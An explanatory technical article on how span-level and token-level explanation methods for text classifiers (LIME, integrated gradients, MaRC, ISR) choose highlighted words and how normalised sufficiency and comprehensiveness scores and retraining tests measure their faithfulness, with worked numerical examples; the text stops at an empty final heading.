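# Span-level and token-level explanations of text classifiers: why normalised faithfulness scores and retraining tests rank them differently

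## What are span-level and token-level explanations, and when is one faithful?

Span-level and token-level explanations are two ways of showing which words in a document led a text classifier to its decision. A text classifier is a program that assigns each document to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, or violation or no violation for a court case. Researchers commonly build one by further training a language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text, on documents with known labels. For each new document, the classifier gives every class a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and predicts the most probable class. The probability of that class is the classifier's confidence in its prediction.

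A classifier's label and confidence don't show which parts of the document mattered. They are computed from millions of learned numbers, and reading those numbers gives a person almost no idea why the classifier labelled a particular review negative. One way to show this is to mark the words in the input that mattered most to the prediction. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls these marked words highlight explanations and notes that most of the techniques work after the fact, without changing the classifier.

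### One review, two explanations

Suppose a classifier reads an invented review, "Famous cast, but the film is not good and drags," and predicts negative with a confidence of 0.95. It reads the review as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rare word may be split into several tokens, so getting one score for the word means combining their scores. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) added them together in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. In the invented review, every word is one token and punctuation does not count.

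A token-level method gives each token its own attribution score, which measures how much that token contributed to the prediction. LIME and integrated gradients are two widely used examples. For this review, the scores might look as follows, where a negative score means the token pushed the prediction towards the positive class.

| Famous | cast | but | the | film | is | not | good | and | drags |
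|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

A reader can manage ten numbers but not the several thousand needed for a long court judgment, so people usually see a rationale instead, which is the part of the input put forward as the reason for the prediction. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, distinguish an attribution, which gives every token a value, from a rationale, which selects a set of tokens without giving them values.

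Jain and colleagues describe two rules for getting from scores to a rationale of k tokens. Top-k selection takes the k highest-scoring tokens wherever they stand. Contiguous selection adds up the scores in every run of k neighbouring tokens and takes the run with the highest total. With k set to 2, the rules give different highlights:

- Top-k selection: Famous cast, but the film is **not** good and **drags**.
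- Contiguous selection: Famous cast, but the film is **not good** and drags.

The unbroken run "not good" is a span. Both highlights explain the same prediction from the same scores. The scattered tokens leave out "good", which a reader needs to make sense of "not". The span includes "good" but leaves out "drags", the second-strongest piece of evidence in the review. The scattered pair has a total score of 0.70 and the span 0.50. A span can never have a higher total than the same number of tokens chosen by top-k selection, because top-k can pick any tokens, including adjacent ones.

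Someone also has to choose the explanation length, k. Where a dataset came with human highlights, Jain and colleagues matched their average length, which was 10 to 30 per cent of the document. Elsewhere they used 20 per cent. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, object that using one scoring method, length and shape for a whole dataset will suit some documents badly. Their method, instance-specific rationalization (ISR), chooses all three for each document.

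Spans carry less of the total score, but the argument for using them is that separate word scores describe phrases badly. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used LIME to explain why a neural classifier rated the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. LIME gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", although only the two words together were responsible. Adding up separate scores assumes that each part of the input contributes independently, which is false for negation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this the linearity assumption and do not necessarily endorse it.

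A language model mixes information between positions, so its internal representation of "good" may also carry information about "not". Jain and colleagues warn that scores computed from such representations, particularly attention weights, can reflect unknown interactions among tokens rather than the importance of the individual token given the score.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show the same difficulty in a long negative film review whose decisive phrase is "very little positive". When they marked the top tenth of tokens by score, established methods tended to pick out "positive" or a token near it. Huang and Chan's own method marked the whole phrase, although it also scores tokens one by one. They chose this single example, and their own method did best on it, but it shows that a token-level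 method can mark a whole phrase when neighbouring tokens all happen to score highly.

A span-level method is therefore one designed to return continuous stretches of text. MaRC (Masked Rationale Creation) does this by fitting a smooth mask over the document, and ISR does it when the user restricts it to contiguous selection.

### Why a set of spans is not a ranking

Attribution scores rank all the tokens, and anyone can cut a rationale of any length from that ranking. A rationale can't be turned back into a ranking, because it only separates the tokens inside it from those outside. The span "not good", for example, doesn't show which of its two tokens mattered more, or whether "drags" should rank above "the" among the eight tokens outside it.

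This matters when a test removes a set share of the text. Ten per cent of the invented review is one token, but the span contains two and doesn't rank them. Thirty per cent is three tokens, and the span doesn't determine which token should be the third. A test that removes text in steps, from none of it to all of it, needs a complete ranking of the tokens. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, therefore scored and ranked every token in their documents before running such a test, for MaRC and ISR as well as for the token-level methods. When a method produces spans, this ranking has to come from the scores underlying them or from an extra rule. A poor result may therefore reflect the ranking, and the spans that a reader would actually see could be better or worse than the result suggests.

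### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation in either form can be wrong about the classifier. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, regardless of whether the explanation is faithful or the model's prediction is correct.

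Suppose the classifier in the example has learned from its training data to label almost any review containing "but" as negative. The rationale "not good" would then be wrong, even though readers would find it convincing. The correct rationale would be "but", which would look to them like a malfunction.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this case, because it could lead the judge to act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

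They also argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided.

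Spans look more plausible than scattered words, even when both are chosen at random. In a user study, Jain and colleagues took rationales from 100 film reviews and asked three annotators to rate how easy each was to read and understand, on a scale from 1 to 5. Human highlights averaged 3.82, random spans 3.80, and random scattered words 2.07. The annotators also guessed from the rationale alone whether the review was positive or negative, and their majority guess was right for 84 per cent of the random spans and 65 per cent of the random scattered words. Random spans are easy to read because they are continuous prose, but they hold no information about what any classifier relied on, so their readability is not evidence of faithfulness.

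Those reviews averaged more than 700 words and the rationales covered about 30 per cent of each, so a random span was long enough to contain whole sentences. Shorter spans can lose this advantage. The spans that Namazov and colleagues extracted from human rights cases averaged 13 tokens for ISR and 18 for MaRC. A legal expert found many of them incomprehensible, including fragments such as "stated that, based" that were cut off on both sides.

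There is also some evidence that more plausible explanations can be less faithful. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared single tokens with pairs of spans while removing equal numbers of tokens. The span pairs agreed better with human annotations, but removing them changed the model's predictions less often than removing the best selection of tokens or token pairs. Sun and colleagues attribute this to spans including words that contribute nothing.

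Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful one will probably never be found. They call for judging explanations by how faithful they are instead, which requires measuring faithfulness.

### Two families of test

Nobody can observe a model's reasons directly, so the usual tests mask tokens, replacing them with an uninformative one, such as the padding token that fills up short inputs. Masking the span in the invented review leaves "Famous cast, but the film is ___ ___ and drags."

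A fixed-model test masks part of the input and records the model's new output without retraining it. If the rationale is faithful, the model's confidence should fall when the test masks the rationale and stay about the same when it masks everything else.

A retraining test masks part of every document in a dataset and trains a new model on the result. The further the new model's accuracy falls, the more informative the masked tokens were. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known test of this kind, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), for images.

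The two families have different weaknesses. Documents full of gaps are rare in ordinary training data, and Hooker and colleagues argue that a model trained on such data may perform worse because the masked input is unfamiliar rather than because evidence was removed. Masking can also change what the remaining words mean. If only "not" is removed from the invented review, the rest describes a film that is good and drags, and the classifier's confidence in "negative" may fall partly because "good" now reads as praise.

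Retraining lets a model adapt to inputs with parts removed, but the model being tested is then no longer the one that was explained, a limitation Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. For a similar reason, Shanklin and colleagues exclude ROAR from their framework for comparing faithfulness criteria. The framework covers tests that change the input to a fixed model, while ROAR changes the model itself.

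Methods that do well on fixed-model scores do not always do well in retraining tests, as Namazov and colleagues reported in January 2026. They explained a classifier of decisions by the European Court of Human Rights, and normalised the fixed-model scores by the model's output on an empty input. MaRC scored highest both when the classifier saw only the rationale and when the rationale was removed, while ISR did well only when it was removed. When the researchers masked the highest-ranked tokens and retrained the classifier, both methods did only moderately well, and a token-level method based on attention weights did best. Namazov and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that MaRC and ISR depend more on whole spans than on the importance of single tokens. Other possible causes are the length of the rationales, the fact that MaRC and ISR both search for text with a large effect on the model's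 output, and the repetition of the same evidence across a long judgment. The evidence that the two kinds of test disagree comes mainly from this one study, which used one dataset and one classifier.

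## How do the two kinds of method choose their words?

Some token-level methods get their attribution scores by deleting words and recording how the classifier's output changes. Others calculate them from quantities inside the network. Span-level methods favour groups of neighbouring tokens, but MaRC and ISR also use a number for each word or token in an intermediate step.

### LIME

LIME deletes words at random and fits a simple model to the results. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it to need only a classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier. To explain one document, LIME goes through five steps:

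1. Make many copies of the document (5,000 by default) and delete random words from each. LIME first draws how many words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then draws which ones.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability of the class.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more words the copy has lost.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probability from the words still present.
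5. Use the coefficients of the linear model as attribution scores.

The linear model has the form g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing. LIME chooses the coefficients w that minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over all the copies, where f(z) is the classifier's probability and π(z) is the weight of the copy. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many words can have a non-zero coefficient, so that a reader can take in the explanation.

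The weights make the explanation local, meaning that it describes the classifier's behaviour near this document. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) gives the formula for them. At the default setting, a copy missing half its words gets a weight of about 0.50, and one missing nine-tenths gets about 0.02. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose how fast the weights should fall as more words are removed. In one of their experiments, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative when the weights fell quickly and positive when they fell more slowly.

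Their analysis also shows that the coefficients settle around fixed values with enough copies, and that for simple models that depend on the presence of particular words, those words get large coefficients and the rest get coefficients near zero.

LIME's default version for text deletes every occurrence of a word at once. If "good" appears ten times, all ten occurrences share one score, so readers can't tell which of them mattered. Implementations for neural classifiers can instead mask each position separately, as the experiments in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* did.

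Random deletion also produces broken text. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad", and argue that a classifier's outputs on such fragments are unreliable. Their variant of LIME uses a large language model to fill the gaps with fluent text. On 150 test sentences, its explanations agreed better with human highlights than LIME's did, which is evidence that they are more plausible but not that they are more faithful.

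A linear model can fail even when the copies are fluent. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear near the document.

### Integrated gradients and other methods that look inside the network

A language model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers. The gradient of the output with respect to one of these numbers measures how fast the output changes when that number changes slightly. Choosing the tokens with the largest gradients can miss important ones, because a token's gradients may be small once its evidence has had its full effect on the output.

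Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a small function, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a gradient score of zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

Their method, integrated gradients, avoids this by comparing the input x with a baseline x′, an input that carries no information. For text, they suggest embeddings made entirely of zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance moved:

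IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the classifier's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the small example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path.

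The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. If a classifier is 95 per cent confident on the document and 50 per cent on the baseline, the scores total 0.45. The formula gives one score for each number in a token's embedding, so a user has to combine them into a single score for the token. Adding them up preserves completeness, but taking their norm, or overall size, loses it and hides whether the token counted for or against the class.

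Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients by axioms because they did not trust the available tests. When an explanation did badly in a test, they could not tell whether the fault lay with the altered input, the model or the explanation. They argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four new uniqueness results. Such results constrain how a method divides the change in output among the inputs, but they do not show that the model's behaviour at points along the path, which are half-faded embeddings that match no real word, reflects how it handles real text.

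Chrysostomou and Aletras use four more token-level methods alongside LIME and integrated gradients:

- Attention uses the normalised weight that the model gives each token when it combines information from different positions.
- Scaled attention multiplies that weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to it.
- Input-times-gradient multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient at the document itself, with no path from a baseline.
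- DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and traces the differences back to the tokens.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLift can give different scores to two networks that compute exactly the same function.

### What the scores do to a phrase

Suppose the phrase "waste of time" adds c to a classifier's log-odds for the negative class when all three tokens are present, and adds nothing otherwise. The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the class. LIME usually fits p itself, but separate pieces of evidence are easier to add up in log-odds.

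The simplest version of LIME's approach keeps each token with probability one half and weights all copies equally. Among the copies that keep "waste", a quarter also keep both of the other tokens, so the phrase adds c/4 on average. In copies without "waste", the phrase adds nothing. The coefficient of "waste" is the difference, c/4, and the other two tokens get the same. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves more generally that an unweighted linear fit over all possible subsets gives each token its Banzhaf value, which is the average change in output from adding the token to a subset of the others.

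The fit describes the phrase poorly. Its intercept is −c/4, so it predicts c/2 for the complete phrase, where the true value is c. For any two of the three tokens it predicts c/4, where the true value is zero.

LIME's own sampling gives somewhat different numbers because it varies how many words it deletes. In a long document, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives each token about 0.30c if all copies count equally and about 0.43c with LIME's default weights. The default weights favour copies with few words deleted, in which the rest of the phrase is usually intact.

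For integrated gradients, the result depends on how the network behaves between the baseline and the document. Suppose the network computes the product c × x₁ × x₂ × x₃, where each x goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the document. At point α on the path, the gradient for "waste" is cα², because the other two tokens each contribute a factor of α. The average of cα² over the path is c/3, so each token gets c/3 and the total is c. A network that computed something else could split the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that reaches only 1.

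Input-times-gradient uses the gradient at the complete document, where removing any one token would destroy the product. Each token therefore gets c.

| Method | Score of each phrase token | Total for the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Linear fit, half the tokens masked | 0.25c | 0.75c |
| LIME's sampling, equal weights, long document | about 0.30c | about 0.90c |
| LIME's sampling, default weights, long document | about 0.43c | about 1.29c |
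| Integrated gradients, phrase as a product | 0.33c | c |
| Input-times-gradient, phrase as a product | c | 3c |

These differences can change which words a reader sees. Suppose three other tokens, scattered through the document, each add 0.35c on their own. Every method in the table gives each of them a score of 0.35c. With half-masking or integrated gradients, top-k selection of three tokens picks the scattered tokens and leaves out the phrase, even though the phrase has almost three times the effect of any one of them. With LIME's default weights, top-k selection picks the phrase. Contiguous selection picks the phrase with every method in the table, because no other run of three tokens has as high a total.

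Removing only "waste" lowers the log-odds by c, because the phrase is no longer complete, but keeping only "waste" preserves nothing. A single score for the token can't express both facts, so none of the scores is simply the correct one. Each half of a fixed-model test depends on a different fact.

### From trained rationales to MaRC

Span-level methods grew out of classifiers that select their own rationales. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A generator selects words from the document, and an encoder makes the prediction from the selected words alone. Nobody shows the networks any human highlights. Training minimises

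prediction error + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches)

where a switch is any point at which the text goes from unselected to selected or back, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. In the earlier review, "Famous cast, but the film is not good and drags," selecting "not good" costs two switches. Selecting "not" and "drags" costs three, and would cost four if "drags" were not the last word. The penalty makes phrases cheaper than scattered words.

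Lei and colleagues found that, in beer reviews, 96 per cent of the words the generator selected for appearance came from sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance, compared with 81 per cent for a comparable attention model. This measures whether the words were on the right topic, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

The two networks can also cooperate by using the rationale as a code for the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a generator that first predicts the label, then selects the first word of every negative document and the last word of every positive one. The encoder can infer the label from the word's position. The rationale is short, continuous and enough for a perfect prediction, but the word itself has nothing to do with the label.

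Yu and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a rationale. It should be sufficient, meaning that it supports the prediction on its own; comprehensive, meaning that the remaining text does not; and compact, meaning that it is short and made of consecutive words. To enforce comprehensiveness, they added a third network, trained to predict the label from the unselected words, and trained the generator to make that network fail. In the degenerate case, the third network would succeed easily because the unselected words would still contain all the real evidence.

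These systems explain classifiers that researchers have trained for the purpose, so they can't explain a classifier that already exists. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2023) applies the same three conditions to a finished classifier. Its method, MaRC, searches for the best mask for one document at a time, without training a new network.

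### MaRC's objective, term by term

MaRC gives each word a mask value λ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the word, and a value of 0 replaces it with padding. Values in between blend the two embeddings:

kept text = λ × word + (1 − λ) × padding

Because the blend is continuous, MaRC can use gradients to improve the mask step by step. It minimises the sum of four terms.

The first term, **sufficiency**, is −log p(kept text), where p is the probability the classifier gives the class being explained. It is small when the classifier gives that class a high probability from the kept text alone.

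MaRC also builds the complement of the masked text by fading out the words the mask keeps and restoring the words it hides. It adds log p(complement) to the objective it minimises, where p is the probability of the class given that text, so the objective is lower when the hidden words give the class little support. Without this term, MaRC could keep only the smallest convincing piece of evidence. Because the term is a logarithm, a fall in p from 0.02 to 0.01 improves the objective as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4, so reducing p still helps when it is already low.

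The third term, sparsity, is the square of the average mask value, which discourages keeping everything. Because the average is squared, the same cut reduces the penalty less when the rationale is already short. Cutting the average from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the penalty by 0.17, while cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by only 0.03.

**Smoothness.** MaRC does not set the mask values directly. Each word i has a weight wᵢ and a width σᵢ, and it shares its weight with its neighbours along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. The mask value of word j is

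λⱼ = sigmoid( Σᵢ wᵢ × exp(−(i − j)² / σᵢ) )

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A large σ spreads a word's weight over more neighbours. The fourth term is −1.2 times the average of log σ, which rewards large widths but less and less as they grow. MaRC can still make σ small where a sharp boundary improves the other terms enough to be worth it.

Brinner and Zarrieß start every word with w = 1.2 and σ = 2. At that width, a word passes on 0.607 of its weight to a word one position away, 0.135 to a word two positions away and 0.011 to a word three positions away. A word in the middle of the text receives these amounts from both sides, so its total is

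1.2 × (1 + 2 × (0.607 + 0.135 + 0.011)) ≈ 3.0

The sigmoid of 3.0 is about 0.95, so MaRC starts by keeping nearly all the text and learns which words to hide. The first and last words start lower, at about 0.89, because they have neighbours on only one side.

The sharing can put a word in the rationale even when the word's own weight is negative. Suppose every σ stays at 2, one word in a long text has a weight of 8, and every other word has a weight of −2. The strong word gets a mask value of 0.99, the words on either side of it get 0.74, and the words two positions away get 0.03. The result is a three-word highlight produced by one strong word. The two extra words may supply context that a reader needs, or they may be words that the classifier ignored.

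During the search, Brinner and Zarrieß add random noise to the embeddings and set 5 per cent of the mask values to 0 or 1 at random. Without this, such a search can end up with odd inputs on which a network behaves unpredictably. They had no suitable human annotations to tune against, so they chose the settings by judging how coherent the resulting highlights were on validation reviews. Although the objective measures the classifier's behaviour, the balance between its terms therefore partly reflects what looked sensible to people.

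### ISR as a search over token scores

ISR starts from token-level explanations that already exist and chooses among them separately for each document. In its fullest form, Chrysostomou and Aletras's algorithm works like this:

1. Score every token with each of the six methods: LIME, integrated gradients, attention, scaled attention, input-times-gradient and DeepLift.
2. For each set of scores, build candidate rationales of different lengths, up to a maximum share of the document. Build each length in two shapes, by top-k selection and by contiguous selection.
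3. Mask one candidate at a time and run the classifier on what is left.
4. Measure how far the classifier's output has moved from its output on the full document.
5. Return the candidate that moved it furthest.

ISR returns the rationale R that maximises Δ(M(x), M(x without R)), where M gives the classifier's probabilities for all the classes and Δ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The simplest choice of Δ is the fall in the probability of the predicted class. For their main results, Chrysostomou and Aletras used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two. The measures they tried performed similarly, except for one based on perplexity, which did worse.

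With a maximum length of 20 per cent and steps of 2 per cent, there are ten lengths. Six scoring methods and two shapes make 120 candidates, though some may turn out to be identical. For the ten-token review, 20 per cent is two tokens, and a few of the candidates might give these invented results:

| Masked tokens | Shape | Confidence afterwards | Fall from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| drags | single token | 0.80 | 0.15 |
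| not | single token | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| not good | contiguous | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| not, drags | top-k | 0.35 | 0.60 |

ISR would return "not" and "drags". If the user allowed only contiguous candidates, it would return "not good".

ISR's search has no length penalty and no sufficiency term. It measures only the effect of removing the rationale, whereas MaRC favours a rationale that supports the prediction by itself. In the "waste of time" example, masking "waste" lowers the log-odds by c, as much as masking the whole phrase does, so ISR does not favour the phrase over one of its tokens. MaRC's sufficiency term favours the phrase because the classifier reacts to it only if all three tokens stay.

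ISR also builds its spans entirely from token scores. It can only choose among the runs that some scoring method ranked highest at some length. If all six methods score a phrase too low, ISR may never test it. Namazov and colleagues changed parts of this procedure for court judgments, but their version also starts from token scores.

The two categories also overlap in other ways. MaRC produces a mask value for each word, and Brinner and Zarrieß built the rationale from the highest-scoring words. They also adjusted token-level methods to favour spans, for example by having LIME mask each randomly chosen token together with the next three. A difference in test results between MaRC and LIME may therefore come from the objective, the smoothing or the rule for selecting the rationale, and the label "span-level" doesn't distinguish between these.

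### Computing cost

MaRC runs the classifier hundreds of times, with gradients, for every document. Brinner and Zarrieß report two to three minutes per text for BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters. BERT-base accepts only 510 tokens of text at a time, so they split longer texts into overlapping segments and fit a mask to each one.

The token-level methods vary widely in running time. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* reports times for 500 medical texts on BERT-base, with a budget of about 1,000 runs per input. The times average about 0.3 seconds per text for a plain gradient, 18 seconds for LIME and 79 seconds for integrated gradients. The hardware was different from Brinner and Zarrieß's, so the comparison with MaRC is rough.

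ISR takes time to run all its scoring methods and then to search. On medical abstracts, Chrysostomou and Aletras's search for the best length took about two seconds per document when they tried every length, and about a quarter of a second when they tried lengths in steps of 2 per cent.

A fixed-model test can use a sample of documents, but a retraining test needs an explanation for every document in the training set. MaRC takes two to three minutes per text, so explaining 10,000 short texts would take 14 to 21 days on one processor. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) reduce this time by training a classifier to produce its own MaRC-style masks in a single run. That classifier explains only its own predictions, so it can't be used to explain a different classifier.

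## What do normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure?

NormSuff and NormComp measure how much of a classifier's confidence depends on the highlighted text. MaRC did best on these scores in the study of human rights judgments. Both are adjusted versions of simpler scores that don't account for what the classifier predicts when given no text.

### The raw scores

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human highlights, defined the two raw scores. Let p(x) be the classifier's confidence in the class it predicts from the full document x, p(R) its confidence in that same class given the rationale R alone, and p(x∖R) its confidence in that class given the document without the rationale.

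sufficiency = p(x) − p(R)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖R)

A good rationale has low sufficiency on this scale, because the classifier loses little confidence when it sees only the rationale. It also has high comprehensiveness, because the classifier loses a lot of confidence when the rationale is removed. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness, for example, means that the classifier became more confident without the rationale.

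For token-level methods, DeYoung and colleagues selected the top k tokens, with k set to the average length of the human highlights in each dataset. To avoid depending on one length, they also averaged each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, and called this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They regarded the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question and offered these scores as a starting point. Researchers still use the raw scores. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for example, uses them to study how removing attention layers from a language model affects the faithfulness of its explanations.

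### Correcting for the classifier's default answer

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) describes a problem with the raw scores, using a classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Annotators had to highlight attacks, so they highlighted nothing in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one ." The classifier predicts "no attack" for this comment, but that is also its default answer for an empty input. The empty rationale therefore had a sufficiency of 0.971, on a reversed scale where 1 is best, although its comprehensiveness was 0.

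Carton and colleagues correct for this with the null difference, which is the gap between the classifier's confidence on the full document and on an empty input, p(∅). They also replace negative differences with zero:

Suff(R) = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R))

Comp(R) = max(0, p(x) − p(x∖R))

NullDiff = max(0, p(x) − p(∅))

NormSuff(R) = (Suff(R) − Suff(∅)) / (1 − Suff(∅))

NormComp(R) = Comp(R) / NullDiff

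Finally, they clip both normalised scores to the range from 0 to 1. Namazov and colleagues took their formulas from this work and used a fully masked judgment as the empty input.

The formulas become simpler when nothing needs clipping. Suff(R) is then 1 − p(x) + p(R), and Suff(∅) is 1 − p(x) + p(∅). Subtracting the second from the first leaves p(R) − p(∅). The denominator, 1 − Suff(∅), is p(x) − p(∅), which is the null difference. So

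NormSuff(R) = (p(R) − p(∅)) / (p(x) − p(∅))

NormComp(R) = (p(x) − p(x∖R)) / (p(x) − p(∅))

Subtracting NormComp(R) from 1 gives (p(x∖R) − p(∅)) / (p(x) − p(∅)), which is the NormSuff of the remaining text. Therefore

NormComp(R) = 1 − NormSuff(x∖R)

This still holds after clipping if the null difference is above zero. So comprehensiveness is sufficiency measured on the words outside the rationale.

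The two scores can differ widely when words interact. If a document's only evidence is "waste of time", which affects the prediction only when all three words are present, the rationale "waste" has a NormSuff of 0 and a NormComp of 1. If a document contains two separate phrases and either is enough for full confidence, a rationale containing one of them has a NormSuff of 1 and a NormComp of 0.

### A worked example

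This example reuses the invented review "Famous cast, but the film is not good and drags," which the classifier rates negative with a confidence of 0.95. We assume that its confidence in "negative" is 0.30 on an empty input, so the null difference is 0.65. The confidences after removal below come from the ISR example, and the confidences on the rationale alone are new.

| | "not good" | "not" and "drags" |
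|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the rationale alone | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Confidence without the rationale | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Raw sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Raw comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| NormSuff (higher is better) | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| NormComp (higher is better) | 0.69 | 0.92 |

For "not good", NormSuff is (0.88 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.89, and NormComp is (0.95 − 0.50) / 0.65 = 0.69. The span is better on sufficiency and the scattered pair is better on comprehensiveness, in both the raw and the normalised scores.

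The choice of empty input can change the normalised scores substantially. Carton and colleagues delete the tokens, Namazov and colleagues mask them, and others replace their embeddings with zeros. If a different empty input gave a confidence of 0.50 instead of 0.30, the null difference would be 0.45, and the NormComp of "not good" would rise from 0.69 to 1. The scattered pair would reach 1.33 because the review reads as praise without those two words. Clipping would lower that score to 1, so the two rationales would tie.

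### What normalising changes

Normalising cannot reverse the order of two rationales for the same document and classifier. Both rationales have the same p(x) and p(∅), so before clipping, NormSuff increases linearly with p(R) and NormComp decreases linearly with p(x∖R). Clipping can only create ties. An explanation method can therefore affect its scores only through p(R) and p(x∖R), and MaRC's objective contains a term for each.

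Averages over many documents can change order, because dividing by the null difference gives more weight to documents where it is small. Suppose document A has a null difference of 0.90 and document B has one of 0.10, and two methods cause these falls in confidence when their rationales are removed:

| | Fall on A | Fall on B | Average fall | Average NormComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First method | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.235 | 0.35 |
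| Second method | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.175 | 0.55 |

The first method has the higher raw score, but the second has the higher normalised score. With two classes, normalisation gives extra weight to documents that the classifier assigns to its default class, the one it predicts for an empty input. For example, if a court classifier gives "violation" a probability of 0.80 on an empty input, a fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.85 counts as 0.67 when the prediction is "violation" and as 0.13 when it is "no violation". When the null difference is close to zero, tiny changes in confidence can move a normalised score from one end of the scale to the other.

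Normalising does not correct for length either. If the rationale is the whole document, p(R) equals p(x), so NormSuff is 1. No text remains outside the rationale, so NormComp is also 1. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that a rationale with many irrelevant words can score well on both measures, and propose removing its tokens at random to detect them. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, found that both normalised scores rose as rationales got longer.

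A score of zero means that a rationale is no better than an empty input, which is easy to beat. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, also scored random rationales. On short film reviews, random tokens had an average NormSuff of 0.38. Four of the five real methods scored between 0.40 and 0.42, and only scaled attention, at 0.51, was clearly better. When they tested a classifier on a different kind of text from its training data, scores often rose for both random tokens and real methods. For a classifier trained on musical instrument reviews and tested on grocery reviews, random tokens had a NormComp of 0.27 and attention had 0.22. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend judging a method by how much it outscores random tokens.

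### Normalising the whole curve

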